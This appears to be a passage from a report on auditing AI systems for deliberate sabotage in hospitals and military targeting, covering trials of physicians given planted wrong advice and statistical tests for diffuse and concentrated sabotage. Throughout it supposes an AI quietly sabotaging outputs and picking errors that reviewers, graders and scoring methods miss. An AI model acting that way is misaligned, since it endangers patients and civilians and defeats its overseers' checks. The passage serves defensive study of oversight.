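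In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) welcomed the study but warned against comparing its results with earlier, less flattering research on political experts, because the forecasts might not be alike. Scores depend heavily on how difficult the questions are. One forecast quoted in the Canadian magazine Policy Options gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. An analyst can score well on questions like that by predicting that little will change. An AI system should therefore get the same questions as the analysts whose scores serve as its baseline.

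*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy and so don't know how good their forecasts are.

American intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive also known as ICD 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. It sets nine tradecraft standards. Among other things, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from judgment, consider alternative explanations and make accurate judgments. Each agency must also run a programme that reviews finished reports against the standards. The directive gives words of probability fixed ranges, so "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent.

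The fixed ranges make scoring possible, but the directive does not require agencies to record how often their forecasts came true. A report can therefore pass review because it is well sourced and clearly argued, and still be wrong. The ranges are also so wide that a system could lower a forecast that should be 78 percent to 57 percent and still write "likely". To catch this, an agency would have to make the system record an exact number for every forecast.

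Scoring forecasts also doesn't detect summaries that leave out an awkward paragraph. To find these omissions, a second reader has to compare a sample of summaries with the original documents.

### Error rates in AI target generation

The public accounts of Operation Epic Fury give the number of targets and strikes but not the share that were wrong. The strike on the school at Minab is one documented error among 13,000 strikes, or 0.008 percent. This is a lower bound rather than an estimate, because it counts only what outsiders managed to establish. Palantir's self-interested denial of fault concerns only that strike, and the anonymous source who told CNN about AI hallucinations in intelligence work gave no rate.

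Even a published error rate would mean little without its denominator. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets, officers reject 200 as mistaken, and 10 of the 800 they approve turn out to be wrong. The system's error rate is at least 21 percent, and the rate among approved targets is 1.25 percent. A military could truthfully publish either number. The first is the better baseline for auditing the AI system because it includes the errors that people caught, but it assumes that the officers were right about all 200 rejections.

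For the figure to be useful, whoever reports it would also have to state who checked the targets and whether the checkers had already seen the system's label. If the checkers consulted the same outdated database that listed the Minab school as a military site, they would have confirmed the error.

### When the baseline already includes sabotage

A system might sabotage its task from its first day of use. If an honest copy would miss 10 cancers in 100 and this one has always missed 15, the hospital will record 15 as normal. Later checks for a rise in missed cancers won't detect the sabotage, however many scans they cover.

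The hospital could expose the gap by having the same scans read independently, either by another developer's system or by radiologists who have not seen the AI's answers. If the other system misses 10, the hospital knows that its baseline of 15 is too high for the task. It still doesn't know why, because a weaker but honest system would also miss 15.

The reference must not depend on the suspect system. Radiologists who have worked beside the AI for years may have learned to read scans as it does. Another copy of the model, or a grader built on it, may share any flaw it has. Biopsy records also depend on the AI, though less obviously, if it helped choose which women had a biopsy.

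Comparison with people doesn't work if the system is better than they are. Suppose radiologists miss 12 cancers in 100, and the AI would miss only 4 if it did its best but deliberately misses another 4. The hospital would see the misses fall from 12 to 8 and have no reason to investigate. Only a comparison with an honest system of similar ability would reveal the four deliberate misses, and such a system may not exist.

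The safest time to collect reference cases is before the system arrives. A hospital can set aside scans with confirmed outcomes from earlier years and keep them where neither the AI nor its supplier can see them, though it will have to add new ones as scanners and patients change. A military headquarters could do the same with old targets whose true use it later established. Because the Pentagon's rule requires it to adopt new models within 30 days of release, the headquarters would need to have those cases ready before it knew which model it would test.

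## Testing how many wrong outputs the human user catches

Hospitals and armed forces count on a person to stop an AI system's mistakes. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before using them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). An auditor can measure how much protection human review gives the same way researchers test automated graders, by planting errors in the user's work and counting how many the user acts on. The catch rate is the share of planted errors that the user doesn't act on.

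Measuring the catch rate requires a comparison group of users who see no AI advice. Suppose 40 percent of doctors who see a wrong diagnosis from an AI submit that diagnosis. If 30 percent of doctors who see no advice make the same mistake, the case is hard and the AI misled only about 10 doctors in 100, but if none of them make it, the AI misled all 40 in 100. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a simulation that counts diagnoses matching a wrong AI suggestion and, for comparison, also has physicians work without the AI.

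### Physicians given deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, called for a random order of cases so that participants could not spot a pattern.

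Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9 percent in the first group and 73.3 percent in the second. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the second.

Those averages understate the effect of a planted error, because half of the second group's cases came with good advice. If that group did as well as the first group on those cases, its leading diagnosis was right in about 62 percent of the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the bad advice.

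A larger experiment came closer to sabotage because its researchers steered the AI's advice toward a harmful choice. They gave 225 physicians written cases in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar emergencies. Hudes reports in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* that physicians made the harmful choice in 49.4 percent of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0 percent when the advice was not steered. Only 2 of the 225 physicians detected the manipulation. These figures are provisional because the study is a 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Hudes's account of it is second-hand.

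Other experiments had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment on automation bias in mammography in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

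### Bad information or automation bias

These results do not prove that physicians defer to machines in particular. A physician who read the same wrong diagnosis in a referral letter might also have got the case wrong. The Pakistani trial compared good AI advice with bad AI advice, so it shows that bad information does damage, but not whether extra trust in a computer adds to that damage. To test that, researchers would need another group that received the same errors from a supposed colleague.

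Sánchez concludes in his review that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* provides some evidence of automation bias. It describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses used remote monitoring data to judge how likely patients were to need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 percent. When a prediction was badly wrong, their performance fell sharply, even if the data displayed with it did not support it. Nearly all the participants were students, though, and experienced nurses might have trusted the data more.

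Users may miss a wrong output because they lack good information, or because they have it and defer to the machine anyway. An auditor who plants wrong doses can measure how often they would reach a patient without knowing which reason applies. The reason matters more when the hospital tries to improve the catch rate. The hospital should give users an independent source if they lack good information, but another source may not help users who already have it and still defer.

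### Physicians who resisted bad advice

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, found much stronger resistance. They first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions but significantly worse in complex cases. They then asked 228 American critical-care physicians to decide treatment in complex cases, hiding the AI's advice in one case per physician. Five experts had already rated every possible decision.

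Physicians who always followed the AI would have chosen the best treatment 31.8 percent of the time. Those who saw its plain recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 47.1 percent for decisions made without advice. They therefore rejected much of the bad advice and may have benefited from seeing it. With another form of advice, designed to leave physicians more room for their own reasoning, they chose the best treatment only 42.9 percent of the time.

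The sepsis result and the steered-advice result are less contradictory than they look. If every physician had followed the steered advice, almost all of the targeted decisions would presumably have been harmful, so those physicians also resisted about half the time. The sepsis system's errors came from weakness in complex cases and were not meant to mislead anyone, whereas a saboteur could pick the errors that a particular physician is least likely to question. The sepsis figures are therefore better evidence about unintentional errors than about sabotage.

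Experience may also protect physicians from accepting wrong AI advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in *Nature Medicine*, led by Orson Xu, in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when the AI was wrong. Primary-care physicians' accuracy held steady even when a wrong diagnosis came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

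Even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. A hospital that wants a high catch rate should have staff record a diagnosis before the software shows its answer. This takes longer, and hospitals often buy the software to save time.

### How presentation changes the catch rate

Recording an answer first does not fully protect users from accepting wrong outputs. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions before seeing the answer of an AI system that cited medical sources. They then rated whether the sources supported the AI's answer, and could change their own answer.

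The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent after they saw the AI's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. To separate these effects, Chanda and colleagues looked only at decisions where the AI could change the result. Physicians who were wrong adopted the AI's right answer 64.3 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong and the physician was right, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 decisions, or 64.6 percent.

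In those 48 decisions, physicians who thought that none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer kept their own answer 23 times out of 25, while those who thought that at least one source supported it kept theirs only 8 times out of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so physicians who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have read the sources more generously. Still, a sabotaging system that chooses its own sources could look for real papers that appear to support a harmful answer, so an auditor should plant some errors with such citations.

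The format of an answer also affects how many people follow it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some received no AI help, and the others received GPT-4's uncorrected output in one of three formats. The table shows how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's when the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong.

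| Format of GPT-4's advice | Radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses usually agreed with the first entry when it was wrong, even though a list seems like the most cautious format because it shows alternatives. GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats, so some of the gap between formats may come from harder cases. An auditor could avoid this problem by planting the same error in every format.

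A hospital can't rely on users to notice when AI advice has misled them. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), misleading AI explanations made 111 medical students less accurate, and the students' confidence did not reliably separate their right answers from their wrong ones. A rule that sends only the cases users feel unsure about to a second reader would therefore miss many of the errors, at least among beginners.

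### Warnings about doubtful advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half also received two nudges, which are prompts that leave the choice to the user. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other rated each recommendation with a number and a traffic light, based on the average judgment of three language models from different families.

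Physicians with the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which of the two nudges helped. It also doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy they restored, because every physician received some flawed advice. For a rough comparison, flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points, after statistical adjustment, in the earlier trial, which used an older model and different physicians.

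Both nudges could fail against a saboteur. A system could perform well on the benchmark and then sabotage real cases, and its high score would make doctors trust it more. The traffic light depends on three other models detecting the error, and the automated graders described earlier usually failed to mark down an answer with a planted wrong dose. If all three models missed the error, the doctor would see a green light beside it. The auditor should therefore include some errors that the warning system is known to miss and measure how often users catch them.

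### Planting errors in a hospital

Participants in all of these experiments knew they were in a study. In both trials with ChatGPT, half of the recommendations in the flawed-advice group were wrong. People who keep seeing errors probably look harder for them, so the catch rate in a busy clinic could be lower. It could also be higher, because a doctor with a real patient has more at stake and can order another test.

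The best way to measure how many wrong outputs users catch is to plant errors at a low rate in their ordinary work. A mammography service could take an old scan with a confirmed cancer, attach an AI report that calls it normal, and put it in the reading queue under an invented name. Someone outside the reading room would have to withdraw the case before it affected a real record. Staff should know the programme exists, but not which cases belong to it.

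Suppose the service plants one error in every 200 scans. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day would see one every four working days, so collecting 100 results from that person would take more than a year. A group of 20 radiologists would produce 100 results in 20 working days. The service can therefore measure the group's catch rate quickly but will have little data on any one member.

Small samples also give imprecise estimates of the catch rate. If readers catch 24 of 30 planted errors, the observed rate is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 63 to 90 percent. If they catch 240 of 300, the observed rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 75 to 84 percent.

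The service should repeat the test, because skills can fade. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4 percent of these examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods without a randomised control group, so something other than AI use may have caused the fall. If AI use did cause it, a catch rate measured in the first month would overstate the protection a year later.

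### Planting errors in a military headquarters

Catch rates measured in hospitals can't be used for armed forces, because a doctor who doubts a diagnosis can usually examine the patient again, while an officer who doubts a target may have nothing to check it against except the database that the AI has already read. A military headquarters therefore has to run its own test, either in an exercise or on a copy of the targeting system that isn't connected to any system that can release a weapon.

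The auditor could plant an error modeled on the Minab strike by taking a site that changed from military to civilian use, restoring its outdated label, and letting the AI nominate it with a high confidence score. Officers catch the error if they look for recent images and reject the target. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence, and this test would show how many officers make the same assumption. The pace has to be realistic, because officers given an hour may catch an error they would approve in two minutes.

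The auditor could base another test on the false report about the Chinese ship. The auditor could format a chatbot's unsupported guess as an official intelligence report, circulate it during an exercise, and count how many readers ask where the claim came from before acting on it.

Testers should also send planted errors through the whole chain of review. If an analyst and an officer each catch 80 percent of false targets, and their misses are unrelated, 4 percent get past both. But if the officer checks the same database as the analyst, the officer may miss every false target the analyst missed, and 20 percent get through. Testing each person separately would not reveal this difference, because each would catch 80 percent in both cases.

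### What to record

For each planted error, the auditor should record:

- the kind of error, including whether it adds something false or leaves something out, and the harm it could have caused;
- what the user saw, in what order, and with what explanation, sources or warnings;
- the user's answer before and after seeing the AI's, and the time spent on the decision;
- how users decided the same case with correct advice and with none;
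- what the user did on catching the error, such as correcting it silently, reporting a fault or asking for an investigation;
- what the user thought had caused it.

The auditor also needs to know how often users reject correct outputs. An officer who rejected every nominated target would catch every planted error but would be useless as a reviewer. If an officer rejects 80 percent of false targets and 60 percent of real ones, the high catch rate mostly reflects a general reluctance to approve targets.

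The AI system and its supplier should not have access to these records. A saboteur could use a list of the errors that each user misses to choose which errors to make and which users to target.

### Why catching an error differs from suspecting sabotage

In the steered-advice experiment, physicians avoided the harmful choice in about half of the targeted decisions, but fewer than 1 percent of them detected the manipulation. They could reject a bad recommendation without wondering why the system had made it, which is usually reasonable because one ordinary mistake is only weak evidence of sabotage.

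Users may not grow suspicious of an AI even after they see the results of many decisions. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI wrongly classified fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. Physicians treated a series of these patients and could have discovered from the feedback that both groups were equally sensitive, but they struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI.

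A high catch rate gives little protection if nobody reports the errors. Suppose officers catch 80 percent of false targets, and a saboteur can keep submitting them until an officer approves one or a report leads the headquarters to shut the system down. If officers report every catch, the saboteur succeeds 20 percent of the time. If they report half, it succeeds 33 percent of the time, and if they report 1 percent, it succeeds 96 percent of the time.

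When staff correct errors without reporting them, they hide the rise in errors that would reveal diffuse sabotage. A pharmacist who corrects a slightly low dose protects the patient, but if the correction isn't logged, the hospital has one less sign that doses are drifting. The hospital can plant errors to measure what share goes unlogged. If staff catch 80 percent of the planted errors and report a quarter of those they catch, 20 percent reach the log. Ten genuine errors in the log would then suggest that the system had made about 50, provided that staff catch and report genuine errors at the same rate as planted ones.

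## Choosing a test statistic for each kind of sabotage

To decide whether a batch of thousands of outputs looks like sabotage as a whole, an auditor usually reduces it to one number, the test statistic, and flags the system if that number passes a limit. The best statistic for diffuse sabotage is the sum of all the outputs' suspicion scores, while the best one for concentrated sabotage is close to the maximum, the score of the most suspicious output. In a large batch, each statistic is nearly useless for detecting the other kind of sabotage.

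The mathematics is simplest if every output has a suspicion score. For a drug dose, the score could be the gap between the system's dose and one that a pharmacist chose independently. The auditor rescales these scores so that the scores of honest outputs follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About one honest output in 740 then scores above 3. Diffuse sabotage raises many scores slightly, and concentrated sabotage raises one or a few by a lot.

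### Sum against maximum

For a batch of n = 10,000 outputs with independent scores X₁ to Xₙ, the standardised sum is S = (X₁ + … + Xₙ) / √n. Dividing by √n, which is 100 here, gives S a standard normal distribution when every output is honest. S therefore exceeds 1.645 in 5 percent of honest batches, so the auditor can use 1.645 as the limit.

Suppose a diffuse saboteur raises every score by 0.05. Nobody could notice that in a single output, because honest scores routinely differ by 1 or 2. But the total rises by 500, so S rises by 5 standard deviations.

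The limit for the maximum has to be much higher, because 10,000 honest outputs have 10,000 chances to produce an extreme score. The Bonferroni correction divides the false positive rate of 0.05 equally among the outputs, so each honest output may exceed the limit with a probability of 5 in a million, which corresponds to a score of about 4.4. Raising every score by 0.05 hardly changes the chance that any of them exceeds this limit.

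Suppose a concentrated saboteur raises one score by 6. S rises by only 6 / 100 = 0.06, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. But the raised score will exceed 4.4 unless chance lowers it by more than 1.6.

| Batch of 10,000 outputs | Flagged by the sum | Flagged by the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 5% | 5% |
| Every score raised by 0.05 | Over 99.9% | 6% |
| One score raised by 6 | 6% | 95% |

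These are the right statistics because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test for a given false positive rate flags the batches with the highest likelihood ratio. If sabotage raises every score by δ, the ratio for a batch is exp(δ(X₁ + … + Xₙ) − nδ²/2). This formula depends on the scores only through their sum, so an auditor who knows the sum gains nothing from the individual scores.

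If sabotage raises the score of one unknown output by μ, the ratio is instead the average of exp(μXᵢ − μ²/2) over all the outputs. With μ = 6, an output that scores 3 adds 1 to the sum and one that scores 6 adds about 66 million, so the ratio depends almost entirely on the largest score.

An auditor who doesn't know which kind of sabotage to expect can run both tests, each with a false positive rate of 2.5 percent. The limits rise to 1.96 for the sum and about 4.6 for the maximum. In this example, the sum still flags over 99 percent of the diffuse batches, and the maximum flags about 93 percent of the concentrated ones. Running both tests reduces power only slightly, so there is seldom a good reason to run only one.

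The maximum, however, requires a score for how strange each error was. If a hospital's log records only whether each scan reading was right or wrong, the auditor can only count the errors, which is a sum. In a military system, if the worst output is a false target, the score has to be ready before the strike.

### Sabotage between the two extremes

A saboteur might do moderate harm to each of 100 outputs in 10,000. Donoho and Jin (2004) studied this kind of problem in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*. One of their examples was detecting a bioweapon attack early, when a few places have slightly raised rates of a symptom but no single place stands out yet.

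They compared two descriptions of a batch. In the first, the batch is honest and every score comes from the standard normal distribution, N(0, 1). In the second, each score comes from N(0, 1) with probability 1 − ε and from N(μ, 1), which has mean μ and the same spread, with probability ε. For an auditor, ε is the share of outputs that the system sabotages, and μ is how much sabotage raises a score. Statisticians call the second description a sparse mixture when ε is small.

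To see what happens in large batches, Donoho and Jin wrote both quantities in terms of n:

- ε = n^(−β), where β measures how rare the sabotage is. With n = 10,000, β = 1/2 means about 100 sabotaged outputs, β = 3/4 means about 10 and β = 1 means about one.
- μ = √(2r log n), where log is the natural logarithm and r measures how strong the sabotage is. With n = 10,000, r = 1 gives a shift of 4.3, close to the Bonferroni limit.

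Sabotage is hard to detect when β is between 1/2 and 1 and r is below 1. It then raises the standardised sum of the scores by about n^(1/2 − β) × μ, which shrinks toward zero as the batch grows. The sabotaged scores also average less than the highest honest scores, so they may not be the highest in the batch.

An auditor can still count how many scores lie above some intermediate cut-off, √(2q log n), where a larger q means a higher cut-off. If we ignore slowly changing factors, about n^(1 − q) honest scores pass it, and that count varies by chance by about its square root. About n^(1 − β − (√q − √r)²) sabotaged scores also pass. Dividing the sabotaged count by the chance variation gives n raised to the power (1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)². If some choice of q makes that power positive, the excess becomes much larger than the chance variation as n grows.

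When r is below 1/4, the best choice is q = 4r, a cut-off at twice the shift μ. Far fewer sabotaged outputs score that high, but honest outputs thin out even faster. The power of n is then r − (β − 1/2). When r is 1/4 or more, the best choice is q = 1, because honest scores almost never go higher and there is nothing to gain by looking further out. Setting the power of n to zero in each case gives the detection boundary r*(β), the strength at which sabotage of a given rarity becomes detectable:

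- r*(β) = β − 1/2 for β from 1/2 to 3/4;
- r*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² for β from 3/4 to 1.

*Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) credits this boundary to Yuri Ingster and Jin, who found it independently. If r is above r*(β), both error rates of the best test shrink to zero as n grows. *Detection of Sparse Mixtures* (2018) explains that if r is below r*(β), the best test flags sabotaged batches no more often than honest ones in the limit.

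The maximum's boundary is (1 − √(1 − β))² over the whole range. It therefore matches the best possible test when β is 3/4 or more, but does worse when sabotage is more common. Fisher's method, which pools many tests by adding the logarithms of their p-values, fails whenever β exceeds 1/2.

When β is below 1/2, sabotage is common enough for the sum to work again as a test statistic. According to *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019), this dense range has its own boundary.

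### Higher criticism

The likelihood ratio test for a sparse mixture requires the auditor to know ε and μ in advance, and nobody auditing an AI system would know them. Donoho and Jin's higher-criticism statistic detects sabotage everywhere above the boundary and requires neither value.

The idea comes from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and reports that 11 are significant at the 5 percent level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey suggested measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds the number expected by chance, in standard deviations. The psychologist's result is −0.43.

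Donoho and Jin repeated Tukey's comparison at every significance level up to a chosen maximum, often 50 percent, and kept the largest result. The auditor first turns each score into a p-value, the probability that an honest output would score at least as high, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. If p(i) is the i-th smallest, the statistic is

HC = the largest value of √n × (i/n − p(i)) / √(p(i) × (1 − p(i))), for i from 1 to n/2.

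The fraction i/n is the share of outputs with a p-value of p(i) or less, and p(i) is the share expected by chance. The denominator converts the difference into standard deviations.

The smallest p-values can make the higher criticism statistic huge even in honest batches. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, therefore recommend skipping p-values of 1/n or less, where n is the number of scores. In their simulations, the limit for a 5 percent false positive rate with this modified version is 3.22 for 5,000 scores and 3.26 for 25,000. Lowering the rate to 0.1 percent raises the limit for 5,000 scores to 5.02, compared with 30.36 for the original version.

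If a saboteur harms 100 outputs in 10,000 and raises each of their scores by 2, the batch will have about 29 scores above 3. An honest batch has about 13.5, with a standard deviation of 3.7, so the excess is 4.3 standard deviations. The excess above 2 is only 3.2 standard deviations, even though half of the sabotaged outputs score above 2. The sum would flag this batch 64 percent of the time and the maximum 57 percent. Higher criticism would flag it at least 76 percent of the time, because the number of scores above 3 alone pushes it past its limit that often.

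The gain is modest but useful. Higher criticism is a sensible third test beside the sum and the maximum, because a saboteur who knows that the auditor uses only those two could affect too few cases for the sum to detect and change each one too little for the maximum to detect.

### Where no test works

Suppose the saboteur harms about 10 outputs in 10,000 and raises each of their scores by 1. With β = 3/4, the boundary is r* = 1/4, or a shift of 2.1, so a shift of 1 is well below the boundary. A direct calculation for this batch size shows that no test with a 5 percent false positive rate can flag such a batch more than 8 percent of the time.

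More data would help if the saboteur kept sabotaging at the same rate. The auditor would need about 11 million outputs for the sum to catch 95 percent of such saboteurs. A national mammography programme might eventually collect that many, but a headquarters that receives 500 intelligence summaries a day would need about 60 years. A saboteur could also reduce its rate as the log grew.

The boundary is more useful for ruling tests out than for showing that one will work, because sabotage above it may still go undetected in a batch of realistic size. In a batch of 10,000, ten outputs raised by 2.1 are right at the boundary, and the maximum would flag them only about 15 percent of the time. In simulations with a million scores, Donoho and Jin could clearly separate honest batches from batches in which 1,000 scores were raised by 2.04. But they also calculated a case just above the boundary, with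 β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, in which the expected excess was still below the theoretical limit at ten billion scores.

### Abrupt and protracted diversion of nuclear material

For decades, nuclear inspectors have faced the choice between a sum and separate tests. They check whether a plant's operator has diverted plutonium or uranium, which the operator could take in a large amount at once or a little at a time. Avenhaus (1982), in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, calls the diversion abrupt if the whole amount disappears in one inventory period and protracted if the operator spreads the loss over the whole reference time, such as a year.

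For each period, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF. They take the stock at the start, add what came in, subtract what went out, and subtract the stock they find at the end. With perfect measurements and no diversion, the MUF would be zero. Real measurements have errors, so inspectors have to decide whether a positive MUF is too large to be the result of measurement error.

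In *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (1981), Avenhaus and Jaech assumed that the operator would choose the pattern of losses that was hardest to detect. They found that the most powerful test at a fixed false positive rate was to add up the material unaccounted for (MUF) over the whole year and ignore every stock-taking in between. Under that assumption, taking stock more often doesn't make diversion easier to detect, although it might seem that it would.

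Avenhaus sets out the proof, which starts from a known pattern of losses. For any such pattern, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best way to weight each period's MUF. An operator who anticipates those weights does best to take more in the periods whose errors contribute most to the uncertainty of the yearly total. Against that pattern, the best weights are equal, so the statistic is the sum of the MUFs. Each intermediate stock appears in the sum twice with opposite signs, once as the end of a period and once as the start of the next, so its measurement error cancels.

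The guaranteed power at a false positive rate of 5 percent is Φ(M/σ − 1.645), where M is the total amount taken, σ is the standard deviation of the yearly MUF, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Suppose a plant's stock-takings each have a random error of 1 kilogram, and each month's transfers have a random error of 0.5 kilograms. The standard deviation of the material unaccounted for (MUF) is then 1.5 kilograms for one month and 2.2 kilograms for the year. If the operator takes 8 kilograms over the year in equal monthly amounts, a yearly test with a 5 percent false positive rate detects it 97 percent of the time. Twelve monthly tests with a combined false positive rate of 5 percent detect it about 16 percent of the time.

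If the operator takes all 8 kilograms in one month, the monthly tests detect the loss by the end of that month over 99 percent of the time. The yearly test detects it 97 percent of the time, but the result could come eleven months later. The sum does far better here against a single large loss than it did in the batch of 10,000 outputs, because it adds up only twelve periods and many of the errors cancel. For abrupt diversion, inspectors divide the year mainly to learn of the loss sooner.

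*Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* notes that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the most timely. One compromise is to test the cumulative MUF, the running total since the start of the year, after each period. For a year with two periods, Avenhaus found that a clever operator would take nothing in the first. In the cases he examined, the inspector's best reply was to ignore the first total and test only the total for the year. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) compared several procedures on a model reprocessing plant, including sequential tests, which can raise an alarm whenever new data arrive, and found that none was best in all circumstances.

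A hospital that tests each month of a year's scan readings separately would lose power against diffuse sabotage for the same reason as the inspectors. Like the worst-case operator, a system sabotaging the readings would best avoid detection by missing cancers where honest readers vary most, such as in dense breast tissue.

Even the best test fails if the measurement errors are large enough. In *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring*, Frey, Bakel and colleagues report a low probability of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium at a large plant such as Rokkasho in Japan, even with the most optimistic assumptions about frequent accounting.

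### Assumptions that fail in practice

All the calculations for AI outputs assumed that the scores were independent. Real scores share causes, such as a badly calibrated scanner or a pharmacist who prefers higher doses. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.001, the standard deviation of the standardised sum for a batch of 10,000 rises from 1 to 3.3, and 31 percent of batches without sabotage exceed the limit of 1.645. If the auditor raises the limit to restore a 5 percent false positive rate, the power against a shift of 0.05 in every score falls from over 99.9 percent to about 45 percent.

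Collecting more similar outputs would barely help, because the shared variation grows as fast as the signal. Even with unlimited outputs, the power would stay below 48 percent. The auditor needs outputs from more scanners, more hospitals and more reference readers, so that fewer of the scores share a cause. The Bonferroni limit, by contrast, keeps the false positive rate at or below 5 percent however the scores depend on one another.

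The auditor also has to know how honest scores behave, and the two statistics are sensitive to different mistakes. The sum depends on the honest mean. If the true mean is 0.02 rather than 0, 64 percent of honest batches will exceed the limit. Estimating the mean from 10,000 honest reference outputs would also weaken the test by reducing the 5-standard-deviation signal to about 3.5. Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty. Burr and Hamada (2014) point out in *Smoothing and Time Series Modeling of Nuclear Material Accounting Data* that a standard method of turning MUFs into independent scores relies on an estimate of how the errors vary together.

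The maximum's false alarm rate depends on how often honest outputs score extremely high. If one honest output in 10,000 scores 6 for an innocent reason, such as a typing error in a patient's weight, the maximum will flag about 65 percent of honest batches. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, showed that higher criticism remains optimal for many distributions other than the normal one. But *Detection of Sparse Mixtures* found that it does not reach the detection boundary when scores follow a power law, under which extreme values are much more common.

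Donoho and Jin's review gives an example from genetics of how much a p-value can depend on the choice of honest distribution. They applied higher criticism to the activity of 3,571 genes in two types of leukaemia. When they assumed that the scores of unaffected genes were normal, the p-value for the whole data set was about 0.00005. When they instead shuffled the data to see what chance would produce, it was about 0.01, or 200 times as large.

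Before either calculation, they had subtracted the average gene score from each score and divided by the standard deviation. This is a common way to correct a doubtful baseline, and it works if only a few genes differ. An auditor looking for diffuse sabotage can't use it. If the system has raised every score by 0.05, subtracting the batch's own average removes that increase, so the sum can't detect it. The auditor has to take the baseline from independent reference cases instead.

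The suspicion scores must also be sensitive to the harm. The inspectors' tests in the 1985 comparison assume that the operator hasn't falsified the data, and Avenhaus and colleagues note that inspectors would have to verify this in practice. An AI system may have written the records that the auditor uses to calculate the scores, and it may know which errors the scoring method misses, such as the wrong doses that usually got past the automated graders.

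If a scoring method responds to only one harmful error in ten, a shift that would have averaged 0.05 averages 0.005. The auditor then needs 100 times as many outputs for the same power, or a million instead of 10,000. If a saboteur chooses only errors that leave the score unchanged, each output has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the combined ratio stays at 1 however many outputs the auditor collects. The auditor would need a different measurement, such as a biopsy result or a recent satellite image, before the choice of statistic could matter.

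## Guarding the single irreversible decision

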